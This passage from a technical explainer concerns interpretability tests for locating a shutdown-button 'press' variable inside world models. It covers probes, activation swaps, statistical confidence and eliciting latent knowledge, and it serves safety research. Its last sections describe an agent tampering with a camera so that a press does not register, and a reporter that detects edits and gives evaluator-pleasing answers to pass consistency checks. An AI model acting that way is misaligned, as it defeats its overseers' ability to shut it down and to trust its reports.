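3. They fitted a linear formula that takes the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change, and returns how far to move the state along each direction.

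The edit is

$$h' = h + U_r\,c$$

where the columns of $U_r$ are the $r$ directions and $c$ holds the amounts from the formula. This differs from a swap because nothing comes from a source run at test time. The formula never has access to the state that the model would have had with the new velocity.

A case succeeded only if it passed five checks: the edited velocity, quantities derived from the discs' state such as the distance between them, all twelve future steps, the coordinates that should not have changed at the moment of the edit, and physical consistency. To pass, a trained model had to meet requirements for typical errors and controls, and succeed in at least 80% of cases both where no collision followed and where the original run contained a collision. Ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest to succeed in at least two of three models.

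The researchers then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models, fitting new directions for each:

| New model | Success without collisions | Success with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model fell short in the cases without collisions, but two successes out of three met the criterion set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models. The other controls, which included making no edit, editing the wrong disc and editing at the wrong time, also gave the expected results.

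The directions and formula fitted at one time step also worked one and two steps earlier or later, again in two of the three models. The procedure could also change both velocity components of a disc at once, although the researchers had fitted it only to single changes. These double changes succeeded in about 90% of cases in models trained on single changes, and in 98% when training also included double changes.

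Liu and Chen tried to edit position by shifting one coordinate of a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, but the attempt failed. The intended edit passed the rollout criterion in all three models tested, but so did random edits and no edit at all, and no model passed the test of specificity. This is probably because the shifts were too small for the criterion. If a model ignores a shift of 0.20 and no collision follows, its average error over the rollout rises by only about 0.10 to 0.13 on the paper's scale, while the limit for velocity edits in such cases was 0.29. The same problem arises when a swap that does nothing still scores 50%. The models may well use a position latent, but this test couldn't detect it.

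### Why the edit is an entry point

Liu and Chen call the four directions an entry point into the model's dynamics, not a state. To be a state, the four numbers would have to determine their own values at the next step. When Liu and Chen fitted a linear description of one step, only about 2% to 3% of the effect of a change along the four directions stayed within them. The rest moved into the other 188 dimensions.

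The same two researchers followed the edit further. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, measured the difference between the edited and unedited states at every step. After one step, the original four directions contained between 0.8% and 13.7% of this difference, measured by squared length. But the difference hadn't spread out evenly over the whole state. To find where it went, they carried the initial difference $\delta_0$ forward using the model's local slopes:

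$$\hat\delta_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

Each matrix $J_i$ describes how a small change in the state at step $i$ alters the state at the next step. When the four directions were carried forward in the same way, they contained 87% to 97% of the difference after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve. The difference therefore stays mostly within four directions, but those directions change from step to step and depend on the run.

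Partway through a rollout, the researchers replaced the real difference with the predicted one, $\hat\delta_k$, and the model kept most of the edit's benefit. The typical share kept ranged from 74% to 103% across nine models. They found the same pattern in an LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network with a state of 384 numbers. The LSTM test used six directions and took its initial edit from the state of the run with the real velocity change, so it didn't test whether a formula could supply the edit.

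An engineer who fits a direction for the press at the moment it happens should therefore not expect that direction to represent the press ten steps later. If a probe stops working during the rollout, the model may still represent the press along a different direction. The engineer can fit a separate probe for each step, or judge the swap only by the model's predictions.

### From a velocity to a button press

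The method should transfer more easily than the numerical results. Engineers can check that the model responds to a real press, edit its representation once, let it run unaided, and compare the result with random edits and edits to the wrong variable. The moving directions appeared in two kinds of recurrent network, which also makes transfer more likely. The Othello results show that editing can work on variables with a few distinct values, such as a press, as well as continuous ones, such as velocity.

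No comparable test has covered a rare event. Every run contains velocities, and half of the training runs in the main experiment contained a velocity change. If someone presses the shutdown button in one episode in 1,000, collecting 1,024 presses would take about a million episodes. None of those presses would come with a matching run in which nobody pressed the button, so engineers would have to stage or simulate the pairs. Liu and Chen trained some models without any edited runs. These models typically predicted the future correctly in 88% of cases when given a double velocity change as an observation, but the researchers didn't try the rank-4 edit on them.

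A press is also more abrupt than a small change in velocity, because it changes how the agent responds to every later action. Local slopes were already unreliable for full-sized velocity edits. When Chen and Liu used the slope at the unedited state to predict an edit's effect on the next eight steps, the typical error was 19% to 116% of the effect, depending on the model and the type of case. The error was larger in cases with collisions in each model, and a press may be more like a collision than a gradual drift.

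Several of the criteria for a press are also untested. Every action in the two-disc experiments was zero, so they couldn't show whether an edit makes later actions ineffective. The models had no reward or continuation head, so the experiments couldn't show whether an edit would change such a head's predictions. The models also had no images in which an operator could appear or vanish.

The two-disc world also contained nothing like the operator or the alarm. The researchers changed one velocity and kept the rest of the scene fixed, so the differences they collected contained no correlate. Engineers would get the same benefit from pairs of runs that differ only in the press. If they instead subtracted ordinary runs without a press from ordinary runs with one, they would get something close to N1's class-means direction.

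## Deciding from probe and intervention results together

These tests show an engineer how well a probe can read the press from a latent and how swapping that latent changes the predictions. Either result can be strong when the other is weak. The clearest examples come from image and language models, where researchers measured both on the same network.

### Networks where decoding and use disagree

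Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The network has a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, and computes its answer from an additional CLS token. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape erased. At the middle layers, copying the remaining shape's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The remaining shape was identical in both images, so copying its token should have changed nothing if the token described only that shape.

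In the layers where copying object tokens changed the answer, linear probes decoded the count from those tokens poorly. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying object tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The final-layer result arises because the output stage of a standard vision transformer reads only the CLS token. Once the tokens have exchanged information for the last time, nothing in an object token can affect the answer. The middle-layer tokens seem to have carried a rough signal about the number of objects, since copying one from a three-object image raised an answer of 1 to 2, but never to 3. With about 750 training images for 768 activations, the probes may also have understated what those tokens held. Huang and Chang tested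 20 pairs of images on one small network.

A probe's direction can also mix parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B answering "True" or "False" to factual statements after an instruction to answer deceptively. They started with an existing type of truth probe, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

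Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested on the rest, the gap in changed answers was smaller, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

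Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model used it. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell. The shared features therefore influence the answer, but this doesn't establish that they represent truth.

N1's class-means direction similarly combines a press coordinate with operator and alarm coordinates. In a press with both correlates present, its probe score is 2.65, above the threshold of 1.39. Removing the operator and alarm coordinates lowers the score to 1.00, so the probe outputs "not pressed", but N1 still predicts a halt. Removing the press coordinate instead lowers the score only to 1.65, so the probe still outputs "pressed", but N1 no longer predicts a halt.

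Probes can also fail to show where a model uses something. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* compared navigation puzzles with Boolean expressions in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe on the full activations distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly at all 32 layers, because the questions use different words. But removing a direction that separates visual from textual representations lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points at layer 5 and had no effect at layer 20. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing one direction had a strong effect, even though that direction distinguished the two tasks with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

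Some disagreement is unsurprising there, because the direction is not supposed to encode the type of question. The paper's result for a third model, Emu3, avoids this problem. A probe predicted with 90% accuracy whether a described walk ended ahead of its start or behind it, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same puzzles correctly.

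### What each pattern of results means

For a press latent, the main patterns of results lead to these conclusions. The first row assumes that the press is strongly decodable, so the probe also works on separated cases.

| Result | Conclusion | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the press, but swaps have no effect | The tested predictions probably don't use this latent at this place | Check that the swap method can detect a variable the model does use, then try other layers and swap all copies together |
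| Swaps succeed on ordinary pairs only | The latent stands for a correlate, or for a mixture that may include the press | Change only the press in the input; if the prediction changes, refit on separated pairs, and if not, retrain the model on separated cases |
| Swaps succeed on separated pairs but fail the isolation test | The latent carries the press together with something else | Refit with swaps that should change nothing, or search within smaller components |
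| Swaps succeed on separated pairs and pass the isolation test | The model uses a press variable in the tested situations, provided the latent also passes the controls for learned swaps | Test rare combinations and faulty sensors |
| Swaps succeed, but no linear probe reads the press | The model encodes the press nonlinearly, or the swap has opened an idle pathway | Fit a small nonlinear probe and patch the whole state between runs that differ only in the press |

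A missing swap effect is informative only if the method could have detected one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checked this by swapping activations at every layer between examples with different correct answers. At the best layer, the swap produced the source example's answer in 92% to 98% of cases in all but the smallest model. The smallest model scored 28%, which matches its accuracy without a swap, so the low score doesn't indicate that the method failed. In a world model, engineers could swap the operator latent and check whether an operator appears in the next predicted frame.

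A poorly estimated direction can also produce a null result. When researchers estimated a vision–language direction in Chameleon-30B without real images, removing it had no effect in any of 19 settings. After they re-estimated it from images passed through the model's own image encoder, removing it lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points. Removing a press direction fitted on artificial pictures of a button could have no effect for the same reason.

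N1's class-means direction and N2's "$O$ and $A$" latent both produce the second pattern. Changing only the press in the input distinguishes the two cases, because it changes N1's prediction but not N2's. The remedy is to find a better direction for N1 and to train N2 more.

When an intervention fails to isolate its target, the direction may be wrong or the edit may be in the wrong place. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a language model's activations distinguished factual agreement from mere compliance, but that adding a direction affected both. This is unsurprising, because the researchers computed the direction from both. They suggest that editing individual attention heads might separate the two. Engineers should first refit the press direction on balanced cases, then try editing smaller components if that doesn't help.

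The last pattern can arise when the press depends on two coordinates jointly. Suppose a pressed button lights up in some rooms and goes dark in others. The network stores the light and the room's convention each as +1 or −1, and predicts a halt when the two match. If all four combinations are equally common, the average latent is the same with and without a press. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that a linear probe trained with squared error or cross-entropy then does no better than giving every case the same score. Even the best linear threshold gets one of the four combinations wrong. A small nonlinear probe can read the press perfectly, and swapping both coordinates always transfers it. A later layer is a better place to look, because the network has already compared the two there and a linear probe may work.

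### How many pairs a claim needs

Suppose engineers test a latent on 300 independent separated pairs and every swap succeeds. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so they can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

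because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication, for $n$ above 30. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Pairs that share a run are not independent. If one run has an unusual camera angle that makes swaps fail, it affects every pair that includes that run. Eighteen recorded runs give 306 ordered pairs, but engineers can choose only nine of them without using a run twice. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of interventions on language models, had 290 pairs from 235 source problems and calculated its margins of error by resampling the problems, keeping each problem's pairs together. When there are no failures, this method gives a margin of zero, because no resample contains a failure either. A cautious alternative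 is to count source problems instead of pairs. If none of the 235 problems has a failure, the upper confidence limit on the share of problems with any failure is about 1.3%.

The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Another invented network, N4, sets its press coordinate to 1 only if someone presses the button and either the operator or the alarm is present. Swapping this coordinate always gives the wrong prediction when the source is a remote press, and the right one otherwise. On separated pairs, N4's IIA is 87.5%. If only one case in 1,000 is a remote press, the IIA rises to 99.9%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 random pairs include no remote press as a source. With such a sample, the engineers would correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below 1%, even though the swap fails on every remote press.

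They should therefore report results for each combination of $B$, $O$ and $A$ in the source, and preferably for each of the 64 combinations of base and source. A 1% limit on the failure rate for each of the eight source combinations takes about 300 pairs per combination, or 2,400 in total. Having 95% confidence that all eight limits hold together takes about 505 pairs per combination, or 4,040 in total. The same confidence for all 64 combinations takes about 45,600 pairs in total. A simulator can supply that many, but engineers who stage presses by hand may have to accept looser limits, since 30 remote presses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

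### Looking at results as they arrive

These sample sizes assume the engineers choose the number of pairs in advance. In practice, they may watch the score and stop when it is high enough, or add tests where they expect failures. If they keep checking an ordinary 95% interval, they have many opportunities to stop when the score is misleadingly high.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies statistical methods for this situation to swaps and similar interventions. The main tool is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. Engineers can check it after each test and stop whenever they like.

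The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible failure rate $m$, the engineers start with a capital of 1 and bet that the results will differ from $m$. After $n$ tests, the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 if test $t$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If $m$ is the true rate, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The engineers can therefore rule out any $m$ whose capital does reach 20. With no failures, the largest bet against a failure rate of 1% multiplies the capital by 1.005 at each test, so ruling out that rate takes about 600 pairs. This is twice the number needed when the engineers fix it beforehand.

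A simpler version ignores how much the results vary, and its margin is still 16 percentage points either way after 300 pairs. In Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30. For one compressed digit classifier, betting established at least 90% agreement with the original network in 64 tests, while the simpler version needed 1,141.

Engineers can also test suspected failures more often if they correct for the uneven sampling. For N4, suppose they draw 70% of the sources evenly from the eight combinations and make the other 30% remote presses. Remote presses are then 38.75% of the sources, so N4 fails on 38.75% of swaps. To recover the failure rate under even sampling, they multiply each result by the source's probability under even sampling divided by its actual probability. For a remote press, this weight is 0.125/0.3875 = 0.3226, which brings the failure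 rate back to 12.5%. Asiaee found that uneven sampling of this kind was better at finding failures than at confirming good results. It raised the number of tests for the digit classifier from 64 to 131.

Trying many layers or directions and reporting the best also inflates the score. The simplest correction in the paper divides the permitted 5% error among the candidates. With 60 candidates and a fixed number of tests, each candidate needs about 705 pairs without a failure to reach the 1% limit. Engineers can avoid the correction by choosing a candidate on one set of pairs and testing only that candidate on a fresh set.

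The result still depends on which interventions the engineers choose. The compressed classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

### Sorting inputs by where the press variable works

Engineers who get an intermediate score can also ask which inputs it works for. Li and colleagues developed the grouping of inputs described earlier into a four-step procedure:

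1. Choose a task and keep the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate latent, for example with DAS.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They applied it to a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, answering questions about a list of ten items like those in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They hypothesized that the model looks up an item by its position. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three items and the last. A simple rule based on position picked out new inputs on which swaps succeeded 90% of the time. A classifier that used the model's features raised this to 98%.

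When we apply the third step to N1's class-means direction on the separated test set, the two largest fully connected groups each contain four combinations. One has the three presses with at least one correlate, plus the empty, silent room without a press. The other has the press with both correlates, plus the three cases without a press that have at most one correlate. Neither group includes the remote press or the untouched button with both correlates, so the sorting identifies the two cases the direction handles worst.

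Engineers testing for a press variable should skip the filter in the first step because it would hide N2's fault. Without the filter, the four combinations that N2 gets wrong have no connections.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used a related method that assigns inputs to several high-level models. Each model must reach a minimum accuracy on its share of the inputs, and the method measures the proportion of inputs it can assign to a non-trivial model. A world model might follow the press in some rooms and "$O$ and $A$" in others. An off-switch design could then rely on the press latent only if a classifier could reliably recognise the rooms where the model follows the press, including rooms the engineers hadn't tested.

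### The press or a reading of the press

A latent can pass all of these tests and still represent a sensor reading rather than the press itself. Suppose the network learns about the button from a camera. In all eight combinations, the image shows the button down exactly when someone has pressed it, so a latent for the press and a latent for the image get the same scores. The two latents would differ if someone replaced the camera feed with a recording of an untouched button, because a press would still halt the agent but the image wouldn't show it. If the indicator in the utility function followed the image, an agent could tamper with the camera to change whether a press registered.

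Engineers can add the state of the feed as a fourth variable, which makes 16 combinations. The network can recognise a replaced feed only if its input contains other evidence, such as an earlier frame in which someone connects the recorder. The engineers also need to know what actually happened in each case, because an undetected sensor fault will put wrong labels into their tests.

This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things people cannot check. In the usual setup, a predictor forecasts what cameras will show, and a reporter answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The reporter could translate that state directly or work out what a person watching the cameras would believe. These two methods give the same answers wherever the cameras are reliable.

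The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal by Abram Demski to test a reporter by editing the predictor. The tester picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's current one, then makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer. Unlike a swap, this edit needs no source run. The predictor recomputes everything downstream, the reporter answers further questions, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible. For example, if an edit changes the answer to "Has anyone pressed the button?" from no to yes, the answer to "Will the agent halt?" should change too.

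The Center gives two counterexamples. First, if the reporter's answer depends on many scattered parts of the state, it is unclear what a minimal edit should change. Second, a reporter could learn to detect edits in one part of the state, decode the imagined situation from them, and give the answers a person would expect in that situation. It would then pass every consistency check without translating the predictor's state. Like the swap that works through N2's dormant coordinate, such an edit activates something that ordinary runs never use.

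*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, environment and rewards affect one another. An honest answer is the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that its evaluator would believe. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge jams at "no wind". An agent rewarded for being right about the weather itself would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

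They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all changes to the environment is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may still produce a simulator. The same risk applies to fitting a press latent. If the labels come from a log that omits remote presses, a probe or DAS direction that matches them perfectly has learned to predict the log.

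The second result covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible source of better feedback. They also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. A network might instead represent the finger, the electrical contact and the motor's power separately, with no variable that corresponds to $B$.

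Using several sensors may make the problem easier. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues, speculatively by its own account, that real events and faked readings may differ in structure in ways a detector could use. It says a single yes-or-no measurement is not enough for this, but a video may be. For a shutdown button, engineers could record the camera image, the button's contact and the agent's power use. They could then fake each reading in turn, with and without a real press, and check that the latent still tracks whether the button was pressed.
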